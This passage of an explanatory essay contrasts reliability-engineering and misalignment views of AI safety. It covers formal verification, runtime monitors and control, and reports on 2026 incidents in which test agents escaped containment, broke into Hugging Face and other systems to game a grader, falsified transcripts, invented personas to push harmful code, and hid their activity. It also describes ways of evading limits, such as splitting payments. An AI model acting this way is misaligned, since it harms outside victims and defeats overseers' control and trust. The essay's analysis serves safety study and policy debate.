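The guarantee is still narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it covers only particular ways of running the libraries, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the guarantee no longer holds. The specification also doesn't require a library to do its job, so a document reader that never crashed but returned a blank page for every document could satisfy it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now AI has made proofs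 easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and the right model. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), a software researcher who is very optimistic about verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

A neural network is an exact mathematical object, so researchers can prove some things about it, such as that small changes to an input won't push its output past a certain limit. Proving that an AI model has good aims is much harder, because nobody knows how to write "means no harm" as a formula about a network's numbers. Engineers can write rules about the model's behaviour instead, but the rules may leave out something important, as the objective of Russell's delivery scheduler did.

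Translating requirements from ordinary language into formal language introduces more errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations were usually well formed but often had the wrong meaning. A computer could then confirm a valid proof that an agent obeys a rule different from the one intended.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The proof would show customers that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, and it could help governments check that companies were keeping to limits on AI development. It would not show whether the answer was true or what goals the model had.

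### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, propose extending this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Each system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The certificate could put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing perfect safety.

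For an AI that controls a hospital's heating, the specification could require every ward to stay above 16°C, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure per year. The world model would describe the boiler, the walls and the weather, and the verifier would use it to check that the controller meets the specification. If the model didn't account for someone propping a door open in January, a ward could fall below 16°C even though the certificate was valid.

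A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If ε is the highest probability of harm that the certificate allows, and δ is the probability that the world model leaves out something important, then

actual risk ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at one in 100, the guarantee only limits the chance of failure to about one in 100. Making the proof stricter barely helps, because almost all of the uncertainty is in the model.

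Critics of the proposal focus on this weakness. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the threats people fear most, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology too complicated to model and conditions nobody can measure precisely enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of work on systems that plan with a world model, warns that errors in what such a system observes or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

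Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once and, where possible, overestimating the effects of the AI's actions. Overestimating makes the certificate more trustworthy but the AI less useful, since the verifier will rule out many harmless actions. They also point out that bridges became far safer once engineers had a theory of them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later rate was below 0.4% per decade. But a bridge has only a few ways to fail, and engineers understand them well. The approach looks promising for jobs like hospital heating, but much less so for a general-purpose agent that can negotiate with people, write software and use the internet.

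Both groups could support the proposal without agreeing on what goals AI systems have. A certificate that covers everything the system can do would hold whatever the system's goal was, even if the system could tell when it was being tested. Reliability critics could support the certificate because it resembles what regulators already require of aircraft.

### Does determinism make a system trustworthy?

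Marcus wants to change how developers build AI, and he favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. He contrasts language models with deterministic software, which always does the same thing given the same input.

But a language model can be deterministic too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They had switched off random word choice but still got 80 different answers, because tiny rounding errors varied with the number of other requests the server was handling. After they rewrote the calculations to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change added no information about Feynman to the model, and any mistake in the answer would have appeared 1,000 times.

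A deterministic system can also be hard to predict. If "end my plan" gets a different result from "cancel my subscription", a customer can't know in advance which phrase will work, even though each phrase gets the same result every time. Of the four parts of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measure, determinism ensures only consistency.

Deterministic systems can fail disastrously, and backups don't help if they run the same program. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units tracking its position, both running software from the older Ariane 4 that couldn't handle a number as large as the faster rocket produced. The backup failed first, the main unit failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each of two components fails once in n uses, both fail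 together once in n² uses (once in a million if n is 1,000), but only if the failures are independent. Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input fail together, so their failures aren't independent.

Determinism makes failures easier to fix because engineers can reproduce a failure, change the program and confirm that the same input no longer causes it. Marcus has a stronger case for explicit rules, since people can read them before anything goes wrong. Reading the rules can also expose a misaligned objective. A deterministic version of Russell's scheduler might still cut drivers' breaks every day, but if its objective is a written formula, an alert manager can see that breaks aren't in it.

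### What hybrid systems can do

Hybrid systems already do very well in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. A language model suggested extra points to add to a diagram, and a program with fixed rules worked out everything that followed. If this didn't solve the problem, the language model suggested another point. Claude's work on the 123 libraries and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis divide the work in a similar way. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense here, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again.

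Marcus considers such results a vindication. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argued that leading models had improved because they could now run ordinary computer code. He has a good point about the value of combining language models with code. But the language model still generates the ideas in these systems, so their success doesn't support his view that language models are the wrong core for AI.

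For agents that deal with customers or money, the best substitute for a proof checker so far is runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks each action against fixed rules before allowing it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that this was the only formal approach with demonstrated use in real products, but that its guarantees covered only the next step or the next few. In one study it describes, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight before a rule stops it from booking another.

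Fixed rules can also fail to stop an agent that is trying to get around them. *FormalJudge* (2026), which proposes overseeing agents with formal verification, acknowledges that people who understand such checks could design agents that satisfy them while pursuing hidden objectives. Suppose a bank's software lets an agent pay up to $500 at a time without a person's approval. If the agent misreads an invoice and tries to pay $5,000, the rule will stop it every time, which is what a reliability critic wants. But an agent trying to move $5,000 could send ten payments of $500 instead. A daily limit would prevent that, but someone at the bank would have to anticipate the tactic.

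## How did each group explain the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments?

In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests. The agents were doing hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards in the customer versions to see everything the models could do. Hardly anyone disputed the main facts, but people disagreed about whether the models or the companies had failed.

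### What the three organisations disclosed

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own agents had done it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline had begun leaving each other messages in May, and some had reached the internet. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

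OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 21 July | 30 July and 9 September | 4 August |
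| Scale | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Seven runs, with one agent in each | 10 of 122 runs |
| Did the testers intend internet access? | No | No, but a mistake left it open | Yes |
| Known harm | Agents took passwords and some private data, and broke into part of OpenAI's own network | Agents took data from one company and deleted records; harmful software ran on 15 outside systems | None found |

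Nine of the ten runs in AISI's *Incident Report* came from Claude Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. A fifth is far higher than 1 in 23,500, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and a mistake in some prompts had led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

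Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, considered the Hugging Face breach serious but said its immediate consequences were limited, and warned that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published before most of these events, divides losses of control into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest is "deviation" and the most severe is human extinction. All of the 2026 cases would probably count as deviation.

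### The case for an alignment failure

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was marked, so that they could fool the marker.

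The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Others stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. That looks like instrumental convergence, although these agents gathered resources for a test and not for any larger plan.

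One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. Many misalignment researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason without revealing what they are doing, which would make later incidents more common and more damaging.

Anthropic moved towards this reading over the summer. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, so Claude arguably had good reason to think the systems it found were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm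 more often but carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The reruns also cast doubt on the most encouraging finding in the July report. Anthropic's newest model, an internal one, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which the company took as grounds for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the model from earlier in the attack, it usually kept going, so the good outcome may have been luck. A reliability critic could fairly cite this result as support, because the same model in the same situation sometimes stopped and sometimes didn't.

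The evidence on whether the problem worsens with capability is mixed. OpenAI reports that its models' cheating has become more complex as they have improved, and that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run. Anthropic built a simulated copy of one incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave towards a real target.

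### The case for a security failure

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos said the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker. He thought the outcome still depended on the basic security practices of the past three decades.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, support this reading with a timeline drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

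- 26 May: an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but shut nothing down.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop.
- 5 July: another alert revealed that agents had administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests two days later.
- 10–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
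- 23 July: OpenAI shut down the research models, but it found one copy still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

OpenAI concedes much of this. It already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

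Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" because they think these words help the companies. Investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did may treat the incident as a novel accident instead of a series of management decisions. The outside investigation shows this risk, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit it to the agents' behaviour. It did not assess the quality of the safeguards, so the fullest account of them comes from the company that failed to use them. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they warned that it might have misled them.

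Nguyen and colleagues go further and describe the agents' actions as simply the result of human processes and decisions. But an air-crash investigator who blames poor maintenance still has to find out which part broke and why. If OpenAI's next models are just as prone to attack outsiders to get a better test score, the company's managers need to know that, however good their monitoring becomes.

Gary Marcus also blamed management. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives the tests were poorly monitored. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. Marcus wanted the managers replaced, and added that the "so-called rogue agents" do what they are programmed to do. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint a year earlier that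 AI developers can't control their own systems. The agents' instructions permitted only one way of solving each task, but the agents spent days looking for others. It would be more accurate to say that they did what their training had rewarded, which is roughly how a misalignment researcher would describe it.

Marcus had a better point about how people told the story. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a summary about secret "AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) quoted a response from Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and thought this showed the need for much better testing and containment, but he objected to Patel's language.

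### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tried to reconcile the two readings in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September. They agree with the security experts that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately and that this is mainly a security problem. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

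Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the security experts about what comes next. They write that keeping capable agents under control will take more than applying 30-year-old methods to a new subject. Methods that work on today's agents may not work on better ones, so people have to keep developing new methods. They want investment in three things: research on control, meaning ways to stop an agent from doing damage even if it tries to; tools that make existing research easy for engineers to use; and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. OpenAI had the monitor and the warnings, so its failure was mostly organizational. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore see standards for how AI companies run themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier", in Dario Amodei's phrase.

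Kapoor and Narayanan think misalignment researchers treat a rogue agent as inherently catastrophic because those researchers assume an endless list of dangers will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead name each danger and defend against it. Defending against cyberattacks is now urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and they want similar work on biological and military risks. This approach gives defenders specific tasks, but it protects only against dangers that someone has thought of.

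### What they say they got wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan admit they made three mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, before many people use it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

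The second admission matters most for their argument with misalignment researchers. In their example of a robot that steals paperclips, the owners were supposed to shut the robot down and redesign it. When OpenAI found its agents misusing an internal system, it instead repaired the system and restarted the agents, which is the kind of carelessness the AI Futures Project had expected from AI laboratories.

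The original Knight First Amendment Institute essay also held that keeping control of AI wouldn't require technical breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan still hold that position but now attach a condition to it. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough in control.

They think other parts of their view have held up, especially the continuity hypothesis. This is the idea that dangerous behaviour will appear while systems are still too weak to do great damage, giving society time to react. They point out that the agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce, and they credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

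The record only partly supports them. Claude's January break-in left tracks, but nobody had looked for them, and it went unnoticed until August. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything. OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. These were obvious experiments, and wherever agents explained their interest in altering records, they wanted to deceive the automatic marker rather than people. Their clumsiness is therefore weak evidence of how well they could deceive a person. AISI's agent did try to deceive people. When someone challenged its harmful code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

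### Would extra money do more for control or for alignment?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the next dollar will probably do more good if it goes to control than if it goes to alignment. Let p be the share of agents that attempt an attack and q the chance that an attempt gets past the controls. The share of agents that succeed is then

p × q

Alignment reduces p, the chance that an agent attempts an attack, and control reduces q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, one in 1,000 attempts an attack, and the controls stop 90% of attempts. The company should expect 20 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Making attempts a hundred times rarer would lower that chance to about 2%, and so would making each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. The dispute is over which of these reductions is easier to achieve.

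In 2026, control seemed to take less work than alignment. OpenAI only had to switch on a monitor it already had. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, though extra alignment training did seem to reduce it. OpenAI also found that attempts to compromise its systems could become more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. This measure is hard to classify as either control or alignment, because it changes what the agent tries to do, as alignment should, but needed no new alignment research.

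Misalignment researchers answer that q won't stay small. A more capable agent will get past more controls, and one that aims to get past them will search for gaps. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolation beforehand, but its agents still got out. Once one agent finds a gap and shares it with the others, their attempts are no longer independent, and q for all of them can jump to nearly 1.

In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. AISI thought that the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow and had depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

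Apollo Research adds that control can weaken without any agent defeating it. As AI systems become more useful, companies have more incentive to give them wider access and more important work, so Apollo expects limits on access to erode. It recommends both alignment and reliability research because either a wrong goal or a malfunction could start a disaster.

A misalignment researcher could accept that control is the better use of money in 2026 and still want a lot of funding for alignment now, because alignment research may take years and would have to be finished before controls stopped working. The strength of this argument depends on how soon someone expects much more capable AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect it much later than Daniel Kokotajlo does.

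### Were the agents "going rogue"?

Archer and Nobel Suhendra's Noema essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) rejects the idea of a rogue AI as a contradiction, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to overpower everyone but too literal to ask whether its instructions have become absurd. The essay argues that general intelligence includes the ability to step back and question a plan. Language models can't do this. The essay calls them "plot extenders" because they continue whatever story they are in. On this view, the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of AI's intelligence, and the danger comes from those limits.

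Some agents did appear to step back. A few of OpenAI's left the group on ethical grounds, and Anthropic's internal model gave up its attack. Archer could reply that these were only different continuations of the story, but then it's hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory. People can also question a plan thoroughly and still carry it out, just as students who cheat in an exam usually know what the exam is for.

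The essay's view is closer to that of the misalignment researchers than its title suggests. Stuart Russell's delivery scheduler also carries out its instruction skilfully without checking whether the instruction makes sense, and his argument holds whether or not anyone calls the scheduler intelligent.

### What governments are investigating

In the United States, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Some lawyers argue that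 the AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage that Kapoor and Narayanan say they neglected.

### Competent agents and careless companies

The OpenAI attack seems to have taken skill, since hundreds of agents divided up the work, shared what they learned and achieved things that none of them could have managed alone. But they also made a basic mistake. Many had obtained a correct answer by cheating days earlier, but they had read about the test online and believed that the marker would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the marker didn't check, so attacking Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores. If the agents had known this, they would probably have handed in their answers and left Hugging Face alone, but they would have been no more honest, and OpenAI would have recorded some false passes.

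Ordinary precautions would have prevented it too, or at least cut it short. The security explanation is therefore strong for the best-known case and for Anthropic's four. It is weaker for AISI's, where no agent escaped. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in some runs they behaved badly even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can restrict access more tightly in future tests, but an agent that books flights or answers a company's email must be able to contact strangers to do its job.

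## Does making AI more reliable make it safer?

Reliability critics want engineers to make AI agents fail less often and less badly, using methods that already work for aircraft and power stations. Misalignment researchers don't object to preventing accidents, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes can also finish longer and harder plans, including harmful ones. So some reliability work makes AI safer whatever the agent is trying to do, while other work does so only if the agent is doing what people want.

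### What reliability engineers do

Pan and colleagues, who surveyed the field in September 2026, say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system will work in, and evidence from those conditions. Engineers then use failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways the system could fail, with a cause, a warning sign and a remedy for each. If a sales agent might quote an old price, for example, the warning sign is a mismatch with the current price list, and the remedy is to check the list before every sale.

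The main remedies are much older than AI, and the evidence that they work on AI agents is uneven.

| Method | How it works for an AI agent | Evidence on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several copies do the same step and vote | Over a million correct steps in a row on a puzzle |
| Fault handling | The agent retries, switches to another tool or undoes a mistake | Agents cope well with broken tools in tests; most studies of recovery use simulated tasks or planted faults |
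| Calibrated confidence | The agent passes doubtful cases to a person | Newer models are better calibrated, but their confidence doesn't always separate successes from failures |
| Staged release | A person confirms every action at first, and the agent gains freedom as evidence comes in | Recommended practice, with no measured effect in the field |
| Incident review | Engineers record each failure, fix the cause and check that the failure rate falls | Good data for self-driving cars, but not for agents |

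The most striking result comes from redundancy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent proposed a single move, and the system collected proposals for that move until one led every other by a set number of votes, k. The system also threw out badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong has probably got the reasoning wrong too.

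If an agent picks the right move with probability p, and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, the right move wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is about 99%, with roughly four times the work. Without voting, the first error would come after about 100 moves on average. The real system made every move correctly, using fairly small models.

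This puzzle suits voting well, because every step is tiny and has one right answer, and the researchers could define the steps in advance. Few office jobs have steps like these. The formula also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

Incident review depends on knowing how much people use a system as well as how many times it fails. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with records of self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported that its cars left autonomous mode 224 times, compared with 58 for Zoox. But Waymo's cars drove so much further that their rate was 0.08 per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's was 0.59. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

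AI agents have no comparable public record of failures per hour or per task. Pan and colleagues therefore describe the usual safeguards, such as narrow permissions and careful management of what an agent remembers, as sound practice "rather than controls with quantified effects on field reliability".

### Why a more reliable agent is also more capable

Meyerson and colleagues present their voting method as a route to more powerful AI. They have a point, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes can do more. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before, a plan of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

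H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | About 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | About 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it take on plans ten times as long, even though the improvement looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why the length of task that a model can complete half the time, one of the best-known measures of AI capability, has grown. This length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so it can grow exponentially as the error rate shrinks towards zero. On this account, much of what people call growing capability is improved reliability.

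Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the models made, although models that reasoned before answering were not affected. The formula overestimates how well agents do if they get worse after a mistake, and underestimates how well they do if they notice and correct it.

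Neither correction removes the problem, because the formula is the same for good and bad plans. The increase in reliability raises an agent's chance of completing a 100-step plan from 37% to 90%, whether the plan is to reconcile a company's accounts or to secretly empty them.

Unreliability seems to have limited what AI can do for attackers. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a test of AI systems in realistic computer networks, found that the leading systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied from run to run, they failed at long chains of actions after breaking in, and they set off decoys meant to catch intruders. But a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a group, so no single agent had to carry out the whole attack without a mistake.

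Unreliability protects people less if the agent can try again after failing. An agent with a 37% chance of completing its plan has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, the same as an agent with 99.9% reliability per step has in a single attempt. If failed attempts have no consequences, the more reliable agent is only somewhat more dangerous. But if the first failure alerts people and they shut the agent down, the difference between 37% and 90% matters a great deal.

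Misalignment researchers worry most about plans that require a system to deceive its overseers over many steps without a mistake. If Hägele and colleagues are right that powerful AI's failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, such a system would make mistakes that give people a chance to catch it, but reliability engineers are trying to remove those mistakes.

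### Is safety research capability research under another name?

The same charge applies to safety research more widely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested it by checking whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They combined 12 capability tests into a single score for each model, then measured how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark matched the ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

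| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | How close a model's stated confidence is to what happened | 0.96 |
| ETHICS | Whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Whether it avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | Whether its confidence matches its success rate | 0.20 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Whether it avoids harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
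| Sycophancy | Whether it avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For the Brier score and calibration error, Ren and colleagues make the comparison with accuracy on a single general-knowledge test. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a general gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model that scores higher on TruthfulQA and advertise the improvement as safety work. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

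The two measures of confidence show how easily this can happen. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second (lower is better). The second model scores better because it is more accurate, although its confidence matches its accuracy no more closely than the first model's does.

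This matters for the Princeton study because Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with a version of the Brier score, and predictability makes up a third of their overall reliability score. Some of the improvement they measured may therefore reflect better accuracy. That would strengthen their main finding that overall reliability lagged behind accuracy, because it lagged even though part of the score probably rises with accuracy.

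A safety gain can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models invent fewer facts, their users are better off, whether or not the research is called safety work. The correlation only undermines the claim that the gain needed special safety work. The figures are also from 2024, and the negative result for sycophancy may not hold for current models, since Queen and Zou found that such effects disappeared quickly.

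Later papers try to draw the line between safety and capability differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream research shows what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. For alignment research, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails are therefore more informative than its score of 99.9%. By this standard, raising an agent's average from 99% to 99.9% is capability research, while finding out whether the remaining failures include a catastrophe is safety research. These are sensibly treated as different questions, but their results can't be fully separated, because developers can use a list of failures to build a stronger agent.

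Rabanser and colleagues argue that understanding where agents fail will help accelerate model development. They present this as a benefit of their work, though someone who wants AI development to slow down would consider it a drawback.

Alignment research faces a version of the same problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail may also help a malicious person who controls the model. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover that don't give anyone such detailed control. Reliability engineers do something similar when they restrict an agent's permissions, which makes the agent less dangerous without making it more obedient or more skilled.

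### How good are the answers to the objection?

Defenders of reliability work can point out that unreliable AI is already doing harm. New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal held the airline liable. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court. Rabanser and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

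A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less total harm, because people use reliable systems more. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them, it fails 10 times a day. If engineers cut the rate to 0.1% and the company then gives the agent 20,000 tasks a day, it fails 20 times. As agents become more reliable, companies are also likely to stop having a person check their work, a safeguard that misalignment researchers would most want to keep. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers reviewed what they wrote. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant under such review but unacceptable without it.

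Limiting the damage from a failure is a better answer, because it works whatever caused the failure. A backup that the agent can't reach will restore a database whether the agent deleted it by mistake or to hide something. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to instruct an agent as carefully as they would a junior employee, but to give it as little authority as untrusted software. They add that the agent should not be able to switch off the runtime monitor that checks its actions.

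Limiting the damage an agent can do doesn't help it finish a harmful plan, and usually makes the plan harder. But some damage is permanent, such as when an agent publishes a password, which no backup can make secret again. The limits also have to withstand an agent that looks for ways around them, such as a bank agent that splits one large payment into ten small ones. These limits therefore help both reliability critics and misalignment researchers, but misalignment researchers will trust them less as agents become more capable.

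The third answer is that keeping to limits reliably is different from completing tasks reliably. An agent that always stops at a forbidden action becomes safer without becoming better at its job. An agent that stops and asks for help when it lacks information may even complete fewer tasks, but Pan and colleagues count such a stop as reliable behaviour. They also cite an experiment on systems where agents pass work down a chain of command. In some of these systems, agents in longer chains broke authorisation rules more often even when they completed more tasks.

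But failures to obey accumulate over a plan's steps, just as mistakes do. An agent that respects a limit at 99.9% of its steps will break it at least once in about 10% of 100-step plans and about 63% of 1,000-step plans. To keep the figure at 10% for the longer plans, it must respect the limit at 99.99% of its steps. So if engineers make an agent ten times less likely to make a mistake at each step, and then give it plans ten times as long, they also need to make it ten times less likely to break its limits. If they improve only its skill, the agent will complete more work but break its limits in more of its plans.

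Encouragingly, the most capable recent models in the Princeton study broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a company can usually correct. But the agents had little to gain by breaking a rule in these tests, unlike in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Accidents in which no part fails

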